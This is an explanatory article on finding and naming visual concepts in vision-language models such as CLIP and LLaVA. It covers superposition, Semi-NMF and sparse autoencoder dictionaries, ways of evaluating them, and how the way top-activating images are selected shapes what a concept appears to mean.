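# Finding and naming visual concepts in vision-language models from their top-activating images

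## What a vision-language model computes from an image, and what counts as a concept

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some of these models score how well a caption fits an image, and others answer questions about an image. Both kinds turn the image into long lists of unlabeled numbers. To learn why a model classified a painting as Baroque, or what it detected about the dog in a photograph, a researcher has to interpret these numbers. One common method is to split them into candidate concepts, look at the images that activate each concept most strongly, and name the concept after what those images have in common. This method belongs to interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks.

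### Two kinds of model

The standard example of the matching kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that each output a vector, or ordered list of numbers. The two vectors have the same number of entries, so one can compare them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

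*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The textbook *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains that a batch of N images and their N texts has N × N possible pairings, of which only N are correct. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N correct pairs and lower that of the other N² − N. After enough batches, a photograph of a bus lies close to the words "a photo of a bus" in the shared space, and CLIP can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognize by comparing each image with the category names.

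CLIP cannot generate text, so a model that answers in words needs a language model. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction as a visual encoder, a connector and a language model. The connector is a comparatively small network that converts the encoder's output into the vector format the language model uses for words. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, the visual encoder is CLIP. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that the image passes through the first layers of CLIP and then the connector, and that the language model receives the resulting vectors together with the user's text. The language model then produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

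Training only the connector can be enough to let a language model built for text describe pictures. Parekh and colleagues mostly studied DePALM, a captioning model that joins a CLIP encoder to OPT-6.7B, a language model with 32 layers. Caption training changed only the connector, which compresses each image into ten vectors, leaving the encoder and language model frozen.

Models that write text often use CLIP to encode images, so researchers can look for visual concepts either in the encoder, before any text is involved, or in the language model, where information from the image mixes with text.

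### Image tokens, layers and the residual stream

The image encoder in these models is usually a vision transformer, which begins by cutting the image into small squares. The version of CLIP called ViT-L/14 uses squares 14 pixels wide, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels yields 24 × 24 = 576 of them. The network converts each square into a vector and adds information about where the square was. This vector is an image token. CLIP's vision transformers carry one extra token, the classification token, which corresponds to no particular square and collects information about the picture as a whole. (Once a connector has compressed the tokens, as DePALM's does, the tidy match between tokens and squares is gone.)

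The literature often calls the squares "patches", but *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for much larger pieces. It cuts each painting into a four-by-four grid and gives each of the sixteen pieces to the model as a separate image, which the model then divides into image tokens. Calling these larger pieces "crops" avoids confusing the two.

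From here the tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the token's vector with a new one. Both add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: for each token, the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have output. Every block reads from this stream through a linear operation and adds its own result back in. Parekh and colleagues write the update for one token, going from layer l to the next, as

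h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where h is the residual stream, a the contribution of the attention block and m that of the MLP block. In small models the stream has hundreds of dimensions, in large ones tens of thousands.

An activation is a number that the model computes for a given input. The residual stream holds many activations for every token at every layer. A single activation is not very informative, so researchers treat the list for each token at each layer as a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, called the activation space. A concept can be represented by a direction in this space, and "the activation of a concept" means how strongly that direction is present in a vector. Suppose the space has only three dimensions and the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). An image with the vector (3, 4, 1) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5 along it, while an image with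 the vector (4, −3, 1) scores 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, although its entries are just as large in magnitude. If the direction stood for "dog", the concept would be strongly present in the first image and absent from the second. Semi-NMF and sparse autoencoders, two methods for finding such directions, calculate this kind of score in less direct ways.

A model computes one vector per token per layer, so researchers must choose which to record. The study of sparse autoencoders uses the classification token at several layers of CLIP's image encoder for most of its experiments. Parekh and colleagues record the vector in the language model's last layer from which the model produces the word of interest, such as "dog". This vector is at a text position, but attention has already carried information from the image tokens into it. Limpijankit and colleagues do the same at the first token of the style name the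 model gives as its answer. Each method gives one vector per image or crop, which makes the images easy to rank later.

### Why researchers look for directions

Inspecting individual neurons is simpler than using directions, but some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Each neuron has its own activation, so one can collect the images that activate it most and see what they share. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that respond to curves of a particular orientation, and others that respond to dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. But they also found that neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether a subtle trait connects the three, they generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. These images showed whiskers,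 furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a common trait.

CLIP has such neurons too. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced what individual neurons contribute to the model's output and found that each corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. They used this finding to mass-produce pictures that CLIP misclassifies, by generating images that contain things a neuron wrongly associates with another class. This is decent evidence that the mixture is part of the model's computation and not just an accident of which images people looked at.

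Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret because their possible meanings multiply across connections. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can consider separately.

#### The superposition hypothesis

Training may produce neurons that respond to unrelated things because sharing neurons saves space. Olah and colleagues suggested this after finding an example in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, a neuron that responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, which they called superposition. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, so later layers can usually distinguish which of the two a shared neuron is responding to.

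In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a testable hypothesis. They proposed that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Their word "feature" means roughly what "concept" means here. This is possible because, although a space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions look slightly active as well.

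A small example shows how a network can work despite this. Space five directions evenly around a plane, 72 degrees apart, so that five features share two dimensions. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along its two neighbours are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and those along the other two directions are about −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes all the false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. This fails when two features that are not neighbours are active together, each with strength 1. Each then reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the same step reduces to zero. The inactive feature between them reads 0.62 and is reduced to 0.31, so the only feature left is one that was not active. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and few are active at once.

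Elhage and colleagues found this dependence when they trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions than there were features, then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. A purely linear network, with no step that sets negative values to zero, never did this. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which findings generalize to real networks. Later work tends to make slightly stronger claims. For example, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) write in *From superposition to sparse codes* that recent evidence suggests neural networks encode features in superposition.

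Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, though. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In one, the directions for two concepts are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the two neurons that carry them, so each neuron responds to both concepts. A search for directions would still find the concepts in this case. It might well fail in the other two, where the network represents features non-linearly or builds its representations without separate features.

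A more basic reason to prefer directions applies to the residual stream, whether or not the superposition hypothesis is right. Elhage and colleagues showed in the 2021 paper that if you rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves identically even though all the individual coordinates have changed. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as coordinate 812, to mean anything by itself.

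Neurons inside the MLP blocks are different, since the non-linear step acts on each of them separately, and recent work has weakened the case against using them as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as the units of sparse autoencoders. This is evidence against the assumption that neurons are always the wrong units to study, but it concerns text models and the tracing of computations, so it does not make CLIP's ship-and-car neurons easier to interpret. In vision, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, still regard learned directions as the promising alternative to neurons.

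A concept is a direction in activation space that may correspond to one human-readable idea. An algorithm can always return a list of directions, so we have to check afterwards whether each one corresponds to anything a person would recognize.

### Object concepts and style concepts

An object concept is one whose top-activating images depict the same kind of thing, or a shared property, activity or typical companion of that thing. When Parekh and colleagues split DePALM's activations for the word "dog" into twenty concepts, the top-activating images for one concept showed long-haired dogs. The dogs' surroundings may differ, but the long hair is part of the scene and doesn't depend on the photographer or camera.

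A style concept is one whose top-activating images share a treatment of colour, line, texture or light, or a historical style to which such traits contribute. Limpijankit and colleagues found one labelled "black-and-white engraving with dense crosshatching over textured ground" in a model's activations for paintings and prints. Crosshatching is shading with crossed sets of fine lines. An engraver can use it to shade a saint or a tree, so the concept may stay active even when the subject changes completely.

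Colour can be part of an object concept or a style concept. Brown fur is part of a dog, so it fits an object concept, while a brown tint over an entire print fits a style concept. Art historians use "style" to cover subject matter as well as technique, and many concepts mix object and style. The two definitions therefore classify a concept by what its images mainly share.

### The procedure in outline

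Finding and naming such concepts takes five steps. Researchers run a collection of images through the model and record an activation vector for each. They break these vectors down into a limited number of directions, the candidate concepts, and calculate the strength of each concept in each image. For every concept, they rank the images by that strength and keep the top few; Parekh and colleagues show five, Limpijankit and colleagues 24 crops. A person or another model then proposes a name based on what the top images share. Finally, the researchers check the name and the concept, for example by asking experts whether the images belong together, or by removing the concept and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Recording activations requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet do not normally give their customers, so published studies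 mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Limpijankit and colleagues measured how accurately GPT5 recognizes artistic styles, but they analyzed concepts in two open models, Qwen3 and LLaVA-1.5.

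## How activations are split into concepts

Researchers split activations into concepts by looking for a list of directions such that each recorded vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few of them. This is called dictionary learning, and the list is the dictionary. Parekh and colleagues' method, CoX-LMM, learns a small dictionary for one word at a time. Researchers who want to cover everything a model can detect usually train a sparse autoencoder, which can have thousands of directions.

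### Collecting the vectors for one word

CoX-LMM starts with a word, such as "dog". Parekh and colleagues used DePALM to caption photographs from COCO, which has about 120,000 training images with five human-written captions each. They kept a photograph only if "dog" appeared in both the model's caption and a human one. There is a vector to record only if the model produces the word, and the human caption makes it likely that the photograph shows a dog. This left 3,693 photographs for learning the dog dictionary and 161 for testing it. Some words had far fewer, such as "baby" with 837. Because of this filter, the dictionary describes only cases where the model was right, so it can't show what happens inside the model when it reports a dog that isn't there.

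For each photograph, the researchers recorded the last-layer residual stream vector from which the model first produces "dog". They chose a late layer because, in early layers, the words associated with a concept matched its images no better than random words did. The match improved noticeably between layers 20 and 25.

Each recorded vector has 4,096 entries. Placed side by side as columns, the vectors form a matrix Z with 4,096 rows and 3,693 columns.

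### Factoring the matrix

The next step is to find two smaller matrices, U and V, whose product is close to Z. U has 4,096 rows and 20 columns, and each column is the direction of one concept. V has 20 rows and 3,693 columns. Each column of V lists how strongly the twenty concepts are present in one photograph. Each row lists one concept's activation in all the photographs, which researchers need to rank the photographs for that concept. Z contains about 15 million numbers, while U and V together contain only about 156,000, so the factorization has to use what the photographs have in common because it can't store each one separately.

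Parekh and colleagues use semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, or Semi-NMF, with an added penalty. It chooses U and V to

minimize ‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁, subject to V ≥ 0 and ‖u_k‖ ≤ 1 for every concept k

The reconstruction error, ‖Z − UV‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of Z and UV. The penalty, ‖V‖₁, is the sum of all the activations, and they set its weight, λ, to 1. The penalty encourages sparsity, so that only a few concepts are active in each photograph.

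The condition V ≥ 0 means that a concept cannot be present in a negative amount. Without it, the method could describe a short-haired dog as a typical dog minus long hair, and the top-activating images would show only what the direction represents when its coefficient is positive. Ordinary non-negative matrix factorization also forbids negative entries in U. This method must allow them because the residual stream contains negative numbers, so it is called "semi" non-negative.

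The length of each direction u_k is limited so that the method can't lower the penalty just by rescaling. Doubling a direction's length and halving its activations leaves the product UV unchanged but halves that concept's penalty. Without the limit, repeating this would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making the activations any sparser.

The software alternates between improving V with U fixed and improving U with V fixed. To analyze a new photograph, it keeps U fixed and solves only for the twenty activations.

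#### A worked example

Suppose the activation space has two dimensions and the dictionary contains u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. A photograph has the vector z = (2.6, 0.8). Without the penalty, the best activations reproduce z exactly. Only u₂ has a nonzero second entry, so its activation must be 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. This contributes 0.6 to the first entry of z, and u₁ must supply the remaining 2, so its activation is 2.

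Measuring how far z extends along each direction would give 2.6 and 2.2. Both are too high because the directions overlap, so each score includes part of the other concept's contribution. Solving for the two activations together avoids this double counting.

With a penalty weight of 1, the quantity to minimize is

(2.6 − v₁ − 0.6v₂)² + (0.8 − 0.8v₂)² + v₁ + v₂

Setting the derivatives to zero gives v₁ + 0.6v₂ = 2.1 and 0.6v₁ + v₂ = 1.7, so v₁ = 1.6875 and v₂ = 0.6875. The reconstruction is (2.1, 0.55), with a squared error of 0.3125. The activations add up to 2.375, for a total of 2.6875. The exact solution has no error, but its activations add up to 3, so its total is higher.

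The penalty shrinks both activations here without removing either, but it does remove weak ones. If the photograph's vector were (2.6, 0.2), the exact activations would be 2.45 and 0.25. With the penalty, solving the equations would give a slightly negative second activation. Activations can't be negative, so the second becomes 0 and the first becomes 2.1. The photograph then counts as containing only the first concept.

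### Semi-NMF, PCA and k-means

Other constraints on U and V give other well-known methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles and allows negative activations. K-means sorts the vectors into clusters, so every photograph has an activation of 1 for one concept and 0 for the rest. A photograph of a small black dog with long hair has to go into a single cluster, while Semi-NMF can give it three active concepts.

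Parekh and colleagues compared the methods by passing each direction through the model's output vocabulary layer to get a list of words for the concept. They measured overlap as the average share of a concept's words that also appear in another concept's list. They also used CLIPScore, which is based on the similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a text, to measure how well the words of the most active concept fit new photographs. Lower overlap and higher CLIPScores are better. The last column shows the CLIPScore when random words replace those of the Semi-NMF concept.

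| Word | Overlap: PCA | Overlap: k-means | Overlap: Semi-NMF | CLIPScore: PCA | CLIPScore: k-means | CLIPScore: Semi-NMF | CLIPScore: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.004 | 0.501 | 0.086 | 0.559 | 0.599 | 0.610 | 0.519 |
| Bus | 0.002 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.509 | 0.645 | 0.634 | 0.507 |
| Train | 0.015 | 0.367 | 0.107 | 0.554 | 0.657 | 0.646 | 0.496 |
| Cat | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.627 | 0.539 |

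PCA's concepts share almost no words, but for buses and cats the words fit the photographs about as badly as random ones. K-means produces words that fit well, but about half of them recur across concepts, probably because each cluster centre is an average of whole activation vectors for dogs and so includes what dogs have in common. Semi-NMF's words fit about as well as those from k-means, with much less repetition. The results for LLaVA were similar.

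The main argument for Semi-NMF is therefore the low overlap between its concepts' words. Its CLIPScores differ from those of k-means by at most 0.02, while scores for individual photographs typically vary by 0.06 to 0.09. Parekh and colleagues also tried using the longest recorded vectors as the dictionary, without factorization. For buses, this gave a CLIPScore of 0.667, the best of any method, but the concepts shared 62% of their words. A high CLIPScore shows that words fit the images, but it isn't evidence that a method has separated the concepts.

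Researchers also have to choose the number of concepts. Parekh and colleagues used 20 because it was generally the smallest number that at least halved the reconstruction error compared with having no concepts. For dogs and cats, they also tried 10, 30 and 50. The words fit about equally well, and larger dictionaries tended to have less overlap, so these results don't establish 20 as the true number of dog concepts. Limpijankit and colleagues later applied Semi-NMF to artworks.

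### Sparse autoencoders

With 20 concepts in a space of 4,096 dimensions, CoX-LMM doesn't need more directions than dimensions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a model's full set of concepts does exceed the number of dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have enough directions for this. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct the activations of a larger one, whose own weights stay fixed. In the notation used above, its two halves are

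encoder: v = ReLU(E(z − b))

decoder: ẑ = Dv + b

The encoder takes a recorded vector z, subtracts a learned vector b, and multiplies the result by a matrix E that has one row for each unit. ReLU then sets negative results to zero. What remains is v, the list of activations. The decoder multiplies each unit's activation by that unit's direction, which is a column of D, then adds up the results and puts b back. The columns of D do the same job as the columns of U in Semi-NMF. The simplest version trains E, D and b to minimize

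‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖v‖₁

Semi-NMF and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both trade off error against sparsity, but Semi-NMF gets the activations by solving a small optimization problem for each image, while an SAE uses one multiplication and a cut-off. This makes SAEs practical for very large numbers of vectors, but the encoder has to learn to approximate the solution.

In the worked example with two directions, an encoder with b = 0 and rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) turns (2.6, 0.8) into the correct activations, 2 and 1. The first row differs from the concept's own direction, (1, 0), because it subtracts what the second concept adds to the first entry. So each unit has two directions, one for detecting the concept and one for reconstructing it. When there are more units than dimensions, no matrix can undo every overlap at once. The encoder then needs false readings to be small enough for a cut-off to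 remove, as in the example of five directions in a plane. Many versions learn a separate cut-off for each unit.

The ratio of units to dimensions is the expansion factor. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tested factors from 1 to 64 on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The main layers of this CLIP model have 1,024 dimensions, so a factor of 64 means 65,536 units.

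#### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka

As the worked example showed, the penalty in the simplest SAE also shrinks activations that should stay large. A TopK autoencoder doesn't need this penalty because it controls sparsity directly, keeping the K largest activations for each input and setting the others to zero.

This gives a crowded street and an empty sky the same number of concepts. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that they share the available places. Suppose K is 2 and the batch has two images, one with activations of 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the other with 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for one image and 2 and 0.5 for the other. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the busier image gets three concepts and the plainer one gets one. (Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each unit and has no fixed K.)

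A Matryoshka autoencoder arranges its units in nested groups and reconstructs the input several times, once with only the smallest group, once with the next larger one, and so on up to the full dictionary. The CLIP study used groups containing 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the units, which in a dictionary of 8,192 means the first 512, 1,536, 3,584 and finally all of them. Because one reconstruction uses only the first 512 units, training favours broad, common concepts in those units, and later units can add detail. This nesting can be combined with any of the other ways of enforcing sparsity.

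The nesting is partly a response to feature absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tennis and tennis rackets. In a good hierarchy, a unit for tennis should be active whenever a unit for tennis rackets is. But an SAE can use one fewer active unit by building the tennis direction into the racket unit's direction, and then the tennis unit can switch off when a racket is visible. The tennis unit's top-activating images would then suggest a narrower concept than the model has. Nesting discourages this, because the tennis unit has to work without the racket unit if the racket unit belongs to a later group, but it doesn't fully prevent it. Grandien and colleagues tested current SAE designs on visual data and found that absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies, either by switching the general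 unit off or by gradually weakening it.

SAEs can also split one visual concept into pieces. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), one cause is that standard training treats the concepts in neighbouring image tokens as independent, although a dog usually covers many adjacent tokens. An SAE that takes neighbours into account recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data. On DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, its units corresponded better to concepts and to whole regions of the image. It reconstructed the activations somewhat less accurately, mostly in the fine spatial detail. This suggests that the SAE with the most accurate reconstruction may not produce the most useful concepts.

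### Twenty concepts or thousands

A dictionary for one word serves a different purpose from a general dictionary. The twenty dog concepts show which distinctions are present in the model's activations when it is about to write "dog". A person can look through them in a few minutes, and Parekh and colleagues needed only 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics card to produce them. But they learned the dictionaries for "dog" and "bear" separately, so a direction for brown fur in one may not have a counterpart in the other. A direction in a small dictionary can also represent more than one idea. For example, one of the dog concepts responded to both bulldogs and toy dogs.

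In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) compared five dictionary learning methods on four models, including CLIP. They recorded 600,000 vectors from each model for the images and captions in COCO. With the same number of active concepts per vector, SAEs reconstructed the vectors better than Semi-NMF on all four models, and BatchTopK did slightly better than the other SAEs.

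Parekh and colleagues had far less data, so this doesn't show that they chose the wrong method. An SAE with 4,096 units for their 4,096-dimensional vectors would have about 34 million weights, more than twice the number of entries in the dog matrix, so it could fit those vectors in many meaningless ways.

Training a large dictionary again may not produce the same concepts. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 concepts each on the same activations of SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, changing only the random starting point. They paired the concepts of two SAEs to make the average cosine similarity of the pairs as high as possible. That average was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. But 512 concepts accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and the similarity rose to 0.92 when the comparison covered only the 512 strongest concepts in each SAE.

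The common concepts are reproducible but most of the rest aren't, so it is worth checking a concept's overall activation before interpreting its images. A researcher may still be looking for a concept that appears in very few images, and in that case it would be sensible to train several SAEs and see whether the concept recurs.

### Good reconstructions and random baselines

Finding the same directions repeatedly doesn't prove that the model uses them, and neither does a good reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial data built from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each data point. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 units and the correct sparsity.

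When all the directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which would normally be considered a reasonable reconstruction, but they found almost none of the true directions. A direction counted as found if a unit had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK found 99.9%. In a more realistic test, where some directions were much more common than others, TopK found 43% and the other three found between 7% and 9%. Nearly all of these were the most common directions, which fits the instability of rare concepts in SigLIP2.

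Nobody knows how many concepts a real model represents per dimension, so these percentages don't carry over to CLIP. But they do show that an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well even when it has learned the wrong directions.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations, mostly from the language model Gemma-2-2B, to compare ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions did almost as well on standard tests. A language model's descriptions of their units predicted activations with an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. In a test of editing facts inside the model, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

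This is a serious problem for those tests, but directions kept "close to random" could still learn more than the phrase suggests. Each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting value fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, which allows a component of 0.6 along something it has learned. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for JumpReLU, and the editing score for BatchTopK fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Trained directions therefore contribute something, but many of the usual scores are high without them. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

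Good reconstruction does not guarantee interpretability in vision SAEs either. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for 27 combinations of SAE design, vision model and image collection. All explained at least 89% of the variance. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe what a unit responds to and then predict the unit's activations on pieces of other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 and was not closely related to reconstruction quality. The language model saw only captions of the pieces, so poor captions may explain some of the low scores.

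### Matching units with annotated concepts

A more direct approach is to compare the units with labels people have given to images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO's labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders on the activations of CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 units.

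They treated each unit as either on or off in each image and looked for the unit that best matched each label. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped breast, and a unit is on in 80 photographs, including 60 of those 100. The unit's precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.6. The matching score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.67.

An SAE may spread one labelled concept over several units, so Klotz and colleagues also matched each label with up to three units. Their algorithm selects the best unit, sets aside the labelled images it covers, and looks for another unit that fits the rest. It counts the concept as present if any selected unit is on. These sets consistently matched the labels better than single units did. The method works well if an SAE has separate units for, say, standing and grazing horses, but less well for "striped breast" if the SAE has one unit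 for stripes and another for breasts, because that concept requires both units to be on.

Larger dictionaries have more units that might match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that the scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily with dictionary size, so they subtracted these from the trained SAEs' scores.

#### Changing one thing in an image

A matching unit may still respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. For the label "sports ball", the four top-activating images of one matched unit all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In the bird pairs, they changed one attribute, such as a solid breast to a spotted one. In the COCO pairs, they removed all objects of one kind, such as the umbrellas. After automatic and manual checks, they kept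 2,933 of 3,063 bird pairs and 2,534 of 9,000 COCO pairs.

If the units represent the right concepts, editing a bird from solid to spotted should switch on the unit matched to "spotted" and switch off the one matched to "solid". The perturbation score is the average change in the units for the added attribute minus the average change in the units for the removed one. A perfect response scores 1 − (−1) = 2. For COCO the maximum is 1, because those edits only remove things.

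For untrained SAEs and for random activations, the perturbation score was close to zero and the matching score dropped clearly. Some older measures failed this check. For example, the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a unit's images are, changed little whether the SAE was trained, untrained or replaced by random activations. The drops in the perturbation and matching scores are good evidence that training an SAE on CLIP finds some directions that correspond to human concepts. However, this comparison was easier to pass than the one with nearly random directions in language models, because an untrained SAE has learned nothing.

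The SAEs' matching scores were well below those of linear classifiers that Klotz and colleagues trained on the same CLIP activations using the attribute labels. The activations therefore contain information about the attributes that single units or small groups of units don't capture. Some units were less specific than the attributes they were matched to. The unit matched to orange upperparts responded to orange birds in general, including birds whose orange feathers were underneath. For purple underparts, which are rare, none of the four top-activating images showed the attribute.

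Units matched to attributes that an edit was meant to leave alone still switched on or off in about 12% of cases for COCO and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% seems high for edits meant to change a single attribute. In a blind recheck, people rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had accepted, so imperfect edits may account for part of the problem.

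#### The effect of dictionary size

Adding units to the dictionary didn't always improve the scores. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations for birds, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 units, but the perturbation score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The extra units matched the labels in existing photographs but didn't respond correctly when the attribute itself changed. On COCO, the perturbation scores of TopK and BatchTopK began to fall beyond roughly 512 to 1,024 units. JumpReLU's scores fell only at 4,096 units. Matryoshka's scores kept improving up to 2,048 units but were lower overall. The decline was milder for DINOv2, so it depends partly on the model. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

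That advice may not hold for larger image collections, which contain more concepts to learn. It also conflicts with results based on the MonoSemanticity score, where larger dictionaries do better. That score depends on how similar a unit's images are, while the other measure depends on how well the unit matches a label. For example, a unit that responds only to close-ups of koalas has very similar images but matches the label "animal" poorly.

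A unit that matches no label may still be meaningful, because the labels cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) proposes that a good SAE should recover known concepts with a few of its units and leave the rest free to represent other things. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched units represent backgrounds or low-level visual properties. CUB's attributes describe the parts of a bird, so a unit that responded to soft light or a blurred background would match no label, even if a person could recognize the concept at once from its images.

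## How the top-activating images are chosen, and when they mislead

People can recognize a concept from its top-activating images only if those images are representative of what activates it. Researchers choose which collection to search, how to score each image, how many images to keep and whether to show them whole. These choices can change what the concept appears to mean, even though its direction in activation space stays the same.

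### The probe images

Researchers find a concept's top-activating images by searching a collection called the probe images, so the top images can only show things that the collection contains. Suppose a direction represents crosshatching but all the probe images are photographs. The top images will be whichever photographs come closest, perhaps wire fences and woven baskets, and a person would name the concept after those. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) point out that the choice of probe images determines which concepts a search can find, and that ImageNet is a common choice.

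Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained SAEs on the image encoders of two open vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They had each model describe each concept from its five top-activating images, using image collections of different sizes. The descriptions improved as the collection grew, but the gains became small beyond about 15,000 images. That figure reflects an average across concepts, so it may not hold for rare ones. If a concept appears in one image out of 10,000, a collection of 15,000 will contain only one or two good examples, and the rest of the top five will show something else.

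### Turning many activations into one score

When researchers record one vector per image, as Parekh and colleagues did, each concept has one activation per image, and the images can be ranked by it directly. Recording the image tokens instead gives each concept a separate activation for every token, which researchers have to combine into one score per image. InternVL3's encoder produces 256 tokens per image and Gemma 3's produces 4,096.

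The simplest ways to score an image for a concept are to take the maximum or the mean of the concept's activations across the image's tokens. These two scores can rank the same images in opposite orders. Suppose each image has 16 tokens. In image A, the concept has an activation of 8 on one token and 0 on the other 15. In image B, it has an activation of 1 on all 16. The maximum ranks A first (8 versus 1), while the mean ranks B first (1 versus 0.5).

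| Image | Maximum | Mean | 0.3 × maximum + 0.7 × mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose image A has one token with a strong activation, while image B has weaker activations across many tokens and a higher mean. Ranking images by their maximum activation puts A first, and ranking them by the mean puts B first. If the concept is a small object, such as a tennis ball, A is probably the better example. If it is a texture or a kind of light that fills the picture, B may be better, and the single strong token in A could be an accident.

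The difference matters more when there are more tokens. With 4,096 tokens, an image with one activation of 8 and zero elsewhere has a mean of about 0.002, so it would rank below an image with an activation of 0.01 at every token. The mean also ranks a close-up of a dog above a distant dog, even if the tokens that cover each dog are equally active. Ferrando and colleagues use the mean, which they describe as the typical choice, so their rankings favour concepts that cover a large area.

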